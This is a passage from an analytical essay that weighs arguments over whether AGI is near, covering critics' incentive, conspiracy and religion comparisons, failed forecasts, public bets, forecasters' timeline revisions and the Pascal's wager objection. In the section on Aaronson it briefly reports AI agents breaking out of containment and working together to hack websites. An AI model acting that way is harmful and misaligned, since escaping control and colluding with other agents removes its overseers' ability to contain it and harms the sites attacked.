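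Such cases are strong evidence that the person is sincere, but not that they are right. Leaving a company also does not always mean giving up a stake in AI. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a company that investors soon valued at $30 billion. The witnesses are also less independent than they may seem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most of its employees agreed with Coxon, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at 10%. Heaven points out that many engineers at the leading companies grew up reading Yudkowsky. If a thousand people got their estimate from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than a thousand independent estimates would be.

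Another reply is that companies usually hide the dangers of their products, because admitting them invites lawsuits and regulation. Amodei's September essay led to a lawsuit within a week, in which four customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down. Stan reports that the customers relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements and treated Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as a sign that he knew the legal risk. The suit does not allege that the safety fears are fake.

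But regulation can also help a large company. If mandatory tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earned $20 million. A company's warning that its product may soon outwit humanity also makes the product sound impressive, so it is less credible than an admission that the product makes up software packages that don't exist. The Hugging Face attack is more credible than most warnings because it embarrassed OpenAI and outsiders investigated it. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 may also have been costly, but a company that doubts it would get a good price has other reasons to wait.

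Critics also have interests of their own, including books, audiences and political causes. Doctorow joked in *How to burst the AI bubble* (Ars Technica, 2026) that he was so sick of talking about AI that he wrote a book about it, and now had to talk about it more. Critics have far less money at stake than Amodei or Altman, and Doctorow held the same view in 2020, when there was much less demand for it. But antitrust law has been one of his main causes for years, so he may be quick to see a monopoly behind the fear.

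A defense of the warnings can have the same problem. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* is by a reviewer who had recently taken a course on AGI strategy and who disclosed that GPT Sol 5.6 had drafted the section rebutting Doctorow's claim that AI risk is invented. The section's technical references are right or wrong regardless of who or what chose them, though a skeptic might want to dismiss the section because an AI drafted it.

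### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Other critics explain belief in AGI without accusing anyone of lying. Heaven compares it to a conspiracy theory. He thinks such a theory needs a story flexible enough to survive failure, the promise of a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He admits that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and says he is not dismissing the field's real achievements.

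Much of his essay traces how the belief spread. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a 2007 book, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel then helped set up an annual conference, which attracted more and more students. Legg took the term to DeepMind, which he co-founded. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made Yudkowsky's fears respectable in *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Bill Gates read. This account convincingly explains how a fringe idea reached wealthy people, and it holds whether or not the idea is correct.

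The comparison is less convincing, because each feature Heaven identifies also appears in the history of beliefs that turned out to be true.

| Feature | Heaven's evidence about AGI | A true belief with the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| It starts on the fringe | Legg recalls that talk of AGI in the early 2000s put people on "the lunatic fringe" | Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades |
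| It has no fixed definition | Legg didn't think he needed a clear one | Biologists used the word "gene" from 1909, long before they knew what genes were made of |
| It survives disappointment | Believers postponed their forecasts when GPT-5 fell short | The LIGO detectors found no gravitational waves from 2002 to 2010, then detected some in 2015 |
| Insiders claim to see what others miss | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published a 165-page manifesto called "Situational Awareness" | In 1940 physicists in the US began withholding papers on nuclear fission |
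| It promises salvation | Executives predict cures for disease and an age of abundance | Edward Jenner wrote in 1801 that vaccination would end smallpox |

True and false beliefs can both have all five features, so these features don't show whether a belief is true.

Heaven is unfair to say that believers such as Aschenbrenner do not need "cold, hard facts". Aschenbrenner's manifesto is full of graphs and estimates, and it predicts that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. That may be wrong, but people will be able to check it. Believers in AGI also disagree about the evidence. Goertzel told Heaven that he does not think LLMs will reach human-level AGI. Heaven's best example, a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal, is a poor comparison. When members died, the others concluded that every death was a suicide, and they do not seem to have argued about which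 method of immortality worked.

A conspiracy theory usually explains events by a secret plot. Belief in AGI doesn't involve one, since the companies announce their aims publicly. The theory that executives are spreading fear to win a monopoly is closer to a conspiracy theory. It could still be true, because companies do sometimes conspire, as the agreements on recruiting engineers show. But anyone who rejects AGI because it resembles a conspiracy theory should be at least as wary of Doctorow's explanation of why people promote it.

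### AGI as a religion

In *The AI Apocalypse*, the designer and researcher Ruby Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI to religious prophecies of the end of the world. Thelot finds the same six stages in both: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, a few technologists work out how to control it, and humanity then lives among the stars or inside computers.

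The parallel helps explain why the story is so gripping and why some of its tellers cast themselves as saviors. Thelot also asks who would get into this paradise, a fair question about any technology that a few rich companies control. But the resemblance does not show that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy", as Thelot infers. Thelot illustrates the last-minute rescue with scientists who divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a government would be wrong to ignore asteroids just because they sound biblical.

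In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres call the group "TESCREAL", after the movements' initials, and argue that it inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, including the ranking of people by intelligence.

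They are right that these movements supplied many of AGI's early funders and researchers, and often its moral vocabulary. Someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake may accept harms today that other people would not. But the label covers people who want opposite things, from investors who oppose nearly all regulation to Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban. Even if AGI's early advocates had terrible values, they could still have been right that someone could build it.

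Gebru and Torres's best argument is about testing and has little to do with ancestry. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it. Nobody can do the same for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes. They object to the goal itself, and their objection is more pressing if the goal is achievable. Torres evidently doesn't think AI is harmless hype. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a September 2026 Truthdig article (Torres, 2026), attacks companies for deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent.

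### How an uncertain future attracts money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), explains how excitement about AGI can last so long. Ordinary hype promises something soon, and people lose interest when it fails to arrive. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some vague point in the future, so it is nearly impossible to check now. Belsunces Gonçalves finds uncertainty about what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come, what it will be worth, and how it will affect government, the economy, international relations, ethics and human survival. AI companies fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers.

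Vagueness helps because people can adjust a broad promise after a disappointment. A company that promises a new kind of insulin either produces it or doesn't, but one that promises general intelligence can call a chatbot, a proof or a robot a step towards it.

Venture capital investors can accept this uncertainty because they expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. If a successful AGI company would return 500 times the money invested, an investor breaks even on average with a 0.2% chance of success. If bad news cut the estimated chance from 10% to 1%, the expected return would still be five times the investment. So an investor can put a large sum into AGI while thinking it will probably never exist, and may keep investing after disappointing results.

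Governments face a similar calculation when they fear that a rival will reach AGI first. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of anxiety about Japan. The institute says the program failed even by its own standards. It also worries that believing AGI is near gives governments an excuse to neglect the AI that people already live with. Lawfare points out that US companies used foreign competition for years as a reason not to slow down.

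Belsunces Gonçalves's account explains how the money could keep flowing even if AGI were impossible, but it does not show that AGI is impossible. Belsunces Gonçalves writes in the abstract that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", but later calls its feasibility controversial, which is more accurate. Not every claim about AI is hard to check, either. Amodei's prediction that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years is a good example of deep hype, because nobody can test it soon. But researchers can measure now whether AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026, as he also says.

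Imagined futures have also guided research that succeeded. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, in 1932. The next year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Szilard thought of a way to do it using a chain reaction. Settling their disagreement took experiments on uranium, because Szilard's reading was not evidence for either side. In 1942 a reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

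## Failed forecasts and Pascal's wager

Szilard had his chain reaction within a decade, but researchers have been promising human-level AI for about seventy years. Many skeptics treat that record as an argument in its own right:

1. Since the 1950s, leading researchers have repeatedly predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence.
2. Every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong.
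3. So today's predictions deserve little credence.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they were not. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI. Three years later *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky said it had misquoted him.

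In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus recalls a New Yorker article from the late 1950s that described an early neural network as capable of "what amounts to thought". He also recalls a 2016 talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, who later won the Turing Award, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

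Company heads have done little better recently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true. It was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. However, the site grades the "loudest" predictions, which are probably wrong more often than others.

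Other optimists were also wrong, some more narrowly. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. An OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes about eight months after his deadline.

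### What the failures show

Until an invention arrives, every forecast that it would already have arrived is wrong, so failed forecasts do not by themselves show that it is far off. The forecasts of Simon and Minsky would be wrong even if AGI arrived next year. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. A survey of attempts to build one that November would have found only failures, and the Wright brothers flew in December.

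The record of past forecasts counts somewhat against AGI, since some could have come true and did not. But Simon and Minsky were thinking of hand-written rules and computers far weaker than a modern phone, so their failed forecasts are weak evidence about LLMs.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of a date, including one far in the future.

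### Forecasts by skeptics

In his 2022 essay, the best-known skeptical forecast of recent years, Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be "approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He expected deep learning to be only a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs. His best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program built on explicit symbols beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

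The essay was wrong as a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is still unresolved, but it is partly supported by the fact that companies later turned to tools and to rewards for correct answers. Marcus was also right that reliability would remain a problem.

Marcus's record on mathematics is mixed. Häggström notes that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus also called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points to his 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, which they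 have.

#### Bets

Marcus has also offered to bet on his views, which most people on either side have not done. After Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not take the bet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet with Gary Marcus. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* listed ten tasks in December 2024, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing Pulitzer-caliber books. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus pays $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage pays $20,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Early in 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave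 him a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in February, "I now expect to lose this bet". He conceded the bet in August, although the *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper.

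In Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt explained his mistake. He had noticed that the models knew far more than any mathematician yet did no good research, and inferred that they lacked some important abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others unnecessary. But he added that the models' best work covers only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had wrongly assumed that a system capable of one *Annals* paper would be capable of any.

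#### The Riemann hypothesis

Almost nobody expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came. In July 2025, after AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 Metaculus forecasters still expected a solution in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. About a month before the announcement, Tao suggested 2050. Claude's estimate of the chance that such an effort would succeed within a 40-day window was 0.05%. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users seldom update their forecasts, so an up-to-date estimate would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

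Aaronson did better by refusing to name a date. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. Within about a week of the announcement, bettors raised from 5% to more than 50% the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

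#### Surveys and scorecards

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this and other forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion by July. Benjamin Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He found company heads slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

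Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect yet on economic output or employment. His results depend on the period and the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who overestimated progress that year. It also notes that two people can agree about future test scores and still disagree about AGI if one thinks the tests measure it poorly. So skeptics who underestimated the scores have lost some credibility as forecasters, but the scores alone cannot refute their view of AGI.

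### Forecasters who moved their dates

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with an unusually full record of its members' changes of mind. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Some of the early dates are rough reconstructions.

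| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The table partly supports the skeptics. Between December 2022 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved back by about three and a half years while just over three years passed, so by his own estimate AGI came no closer. The same happens with a forecast that is always "twenty years away." But Lifland's date moved 15 years nearer over roughly the same period, and Kokotajlo's had also moved much nearer before December 2022.

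In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI passes human ability during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year but put the 50% point somewhat later. Progress then disappointed people who had hoped for a leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that AI was improving somewhat faster than in the past but without any very large jumps. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's revision and moved his own date to the end of 2029 that month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

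They moved their dates earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The large change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless there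 is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Others have also revised their views. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

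The November revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said that a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but admitted that they could not firmly explain why their model had been so wrong. The group deserves credit for its honesty in moving its dates this far in both directions, but it may move the latest date again.

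### Aaronson's complaint about moving the test

Aaronson (2026) accuses skeptics of never letting any result count. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he writes that twenty years ago he and many of his colleagues dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world. They said they would expect to see warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and working together to hack websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems, even Millennium Prize problems. "Wake me up when *that* happens!" they said. By September 2026, both had happened.

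Aaronson describes what followed as a "neverending shell game" in which a skeptic says that of course AI can do the latest thing, denies ever having doubted it, and names something harder as the real test. He asks whether people shown the news of 2026 twenty years earlier would have recognized it as the start of a takeoff in machine intelligence. He thinks he would have, and his rule for anyone tempted to revise their answer now is "No backsies". He also concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the century's greatest challenge and that he himself was wrong.

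The complaint is fair when aimed at people who named a test and later withdrew it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland set such a test in 2024, when he said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs would be the least of people's problems. Anyone who agreed with him then but is unconcerned now should explain why they changed their mind.

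De Toffoli and Duede come close to what Aaronson describes. They published their article after the Riemann proof, and in its introduction they call their account of proof, which requires human insight, "a radical new definition". Philosophers wanted proofs to provide insight long before 2026, so the idea was not made up as an excuse. But a new definition needs stronger support than usual when it is proposed just after a machine has met the old one.

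Marcus is harder to judge. He first scolded someone for suggesting that AI might prove the hypothesis, then argued that the proof is little evidence about AGI. He lost the first argument, but he had never said that such a proof would amount to AGI, and the tests he agreed to with Brundage have not changed, apart from small clarifications. Doctorow never set a test, so Aaronson's charge of moving it doesn't apply to him, but this also makes his claim harder to check.

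A test can also turn out to be worse than people thought. Some commentators answered that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, the problem may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, granted this but replied that finding much more efficient AI methods might be "easier than expected" too. Neither remark settles what the proof implies about other work. Aaronson's rule works best as a demand that skeptics who now think the old test was bad say so and explain why.

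### Whether preparing for superintelligence is a Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should live as if God exists. The believer loses some pleasures if God does not exist, but gains an eternity in heaven if God does. In modern terms, the expected gain is the probability that God exists multiplied by the value of heaven. Since that value is infinite, the expected gain outweighs any finite loss, even if the probability is one in a trillion.

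Doctorow thought of Pascal's wager when Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to prepare. Philosophers have criticized Pascal's reasoning for centuries, and Doctorow adds an objection to the AI version, asking "how do you know when you've lost?" He says, without giving a source, that people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create superhuman AI. He adds that Altman wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Musk talks about building a shell around the sun to power AI, and Doctorow asks why, if one sun is not enough, we shouldn't try two, or two thousand.

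Doctorow combines two separate questions, whether superintelligence is so improbable that only an enormous payoff could make it matter, and whether believers have decided in advance what would make them give up. He also conflates the companies spending trillions to build advanced AI with Bengio, who wants to make it safe. Bengio's organization started in 2025 with about $30 million, so most of the spending Doctorow mocks does not go toward the precautions Bengio wants.

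#### Whether the probability is tiny

The blogger Ozy Brennan answers the question about probability in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a Thing of Things post that is not a reply to Doctorow. Brennan agrees that Pascal's reasoning is bad, both because it ignores rival possibilities, such as a different god who punishes Christians, and because people reason badly about probabilities like one in a sextillion, where a small error can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The long shot that looks most impressive probably looks that way partly because someone has overestimated it.

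But the people who worry about AI give much higher probabilities. When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety to estimate the chance of human extinction in the next decade, they said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan thinks those estimates are too high, suspects some groupthink, and would say perhaps 1% if forced to choose.

Governments routinely plan for risks of 1% or less, and people don't usually call this a Pascal's wager. US flood maps mark the areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year, and owners there generally need flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage. After the flood of 1953, the Netherlands designed the sea defenses of its most populous region to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Brennan compares waiting for certainty about AI to the old corporate argument that governments should do nothing about climate change until scientists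 were sure of its effects.

Engineers can estimate flood risk from centuries of water levels, though, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so Brennan's 1% is a guess. Doctorow could answer that the true figure is close to zero because current methods cannot lead to intelligence. That would be a proper reply, but his case would then rest on the claim about methods, and the comparison with Pascal would add nothing.

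A reader of Brennan's post suggests a better version of the comparison. Even if the risk is substantial, one person's chance of changing the outcome may be tiny, so someone who devotes a career to reducing it could be making something like Pascal's wager. This may be a good reason for an individual to choose different work, but it applies much less to a government, which can require tests or restrict a technology directly.

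The other problem with Pascal's wager also partly remains, because a precaution may do harm, for example by protecting a few companies from competition, as Doctorow fears. That is a reason to examine each proposal, as governments do with flood barriers, but it doesn't require treating the risk from AGI as negligible.

#### How believers could know they had lost

Doctorow's question about stopping is a good one, and probability theory offers an answer. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a method can produce AGI at all. If it can, each round of spending has a 40% chance of success. If it cannot, every round fails. The chance that the method works, after *n* failed rounds, is

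0.5 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.5)

The investor's belief falls from 50% to about 38% after one failure, 26% after two and 7% after five. The chance that the next round will succeed is 40% of that belief, so it falls from 20% at the start to about 11% after two failures and 7% after three.

If success would pay ten times the cost of a round, a round is worth funding only while its chance of success is above 10%, so the investor should pay for a third round but not a fourth. If success would pay a thousand times the cost, she should stop after twelve failed rounds. If the prize were infinite, she would never stop, which is the flaw in Pascal's wager. A believer in near-term AGI can avoid Doctorow's objection by putting a finite value on success and saying how likely each round is to work.

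Musk's suns pose a different difficulty, because a believer can always say that the last attempt was too small. Suppose the investor still gives the method a 50% chance, but thinks it will work only after some unknown number of doublings in computing power, from one to ten, all equally likely. After four failed doublings, her belief in the method has fallen to about 38%. But the chance that the next doubling will succeed has risen from 5% to just over 6%, because she has ruled out four of the ten points at which the method might have started to work. She can therefore keep going without being irrational, provided that she gives up after the tenth doubling. Doctorow's criticism applies to her if she adds another doubling whenever the last one she planned fails.

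#### How partial progress changes the sum

A round that fails to produce AGI can still produce evidence about whether the method works, which these examples leave out. For the investor with a 40% chance per round, suppose a failed round would bring impressive partial results 80% of the time if the method can eventually reach AGI and 30% of the time if it can't.

Each failure then multiplies the odds in favor of the method by 0.6, and each set of impressive results multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. After two failed rounds that each produced impressive results, the investor's belief is 72% rather than 26%, which is higher than when she started. If neither round produced impressive results, her belief is about 3%.

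The effect of the partial results depends on how much more likely they are if the method works than if it doesn't. In this example, they have to be at least 1.7 times as likely to make up for a failure. Someone who accepts the comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon would say that a method that doesn't work produces impressive early results just as often, so the belief should stay at 26%.

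Doctorow's post treats the $1.4 trillion as a bet that has so far produced no god, and leaves out the partial progress it has produced. The proofs that followed later in 2026 are progress of this kind, as is the increase in the length of tasks that AI can finish. How much these results should raise anyone's belief that the method can reach AGI depends on whether a method that can't would have been likely to produce them. Many skeptics expected that it wouldn't, so it is harder for them to argue now that a dead end would be expected to produce such results.

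### What each side says would change its mind

Marcus and Brundage come closest to a shared test, agreeing that if an AI could perform eight of their ten tasks, that would be "strong evidence" that it had achieved the generality in AGI. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or human experts, so the AI would also have to do at least two of the hardest four, which are writing prize-worthy books, writing prize-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Many people could reasonably call a system AGI before it got that far. Brundage loses the bet if no AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, but a near miss would be little evidence against his broader view.

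Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects the prediction to be "clearly falsified" by the middle of that year. It also criticizes the company because some of its statements imply a probability above 50% and others do not. A forecaster who gives no probability can say afterwards that they only meant the outcome was possible.

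Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later when progress in 2025 fell behind their scenario, and earlier when METR found that AI was speeding up research. Their latest forecast will have failed if companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and there has been no deliberate slowdown.

In his April post, Doctorow does not name any result that would persuade him that current techniques lead to intelligence. He offers to help fight the "evil god" only after a political struggle is won, and he does not say how he would recognize the god.
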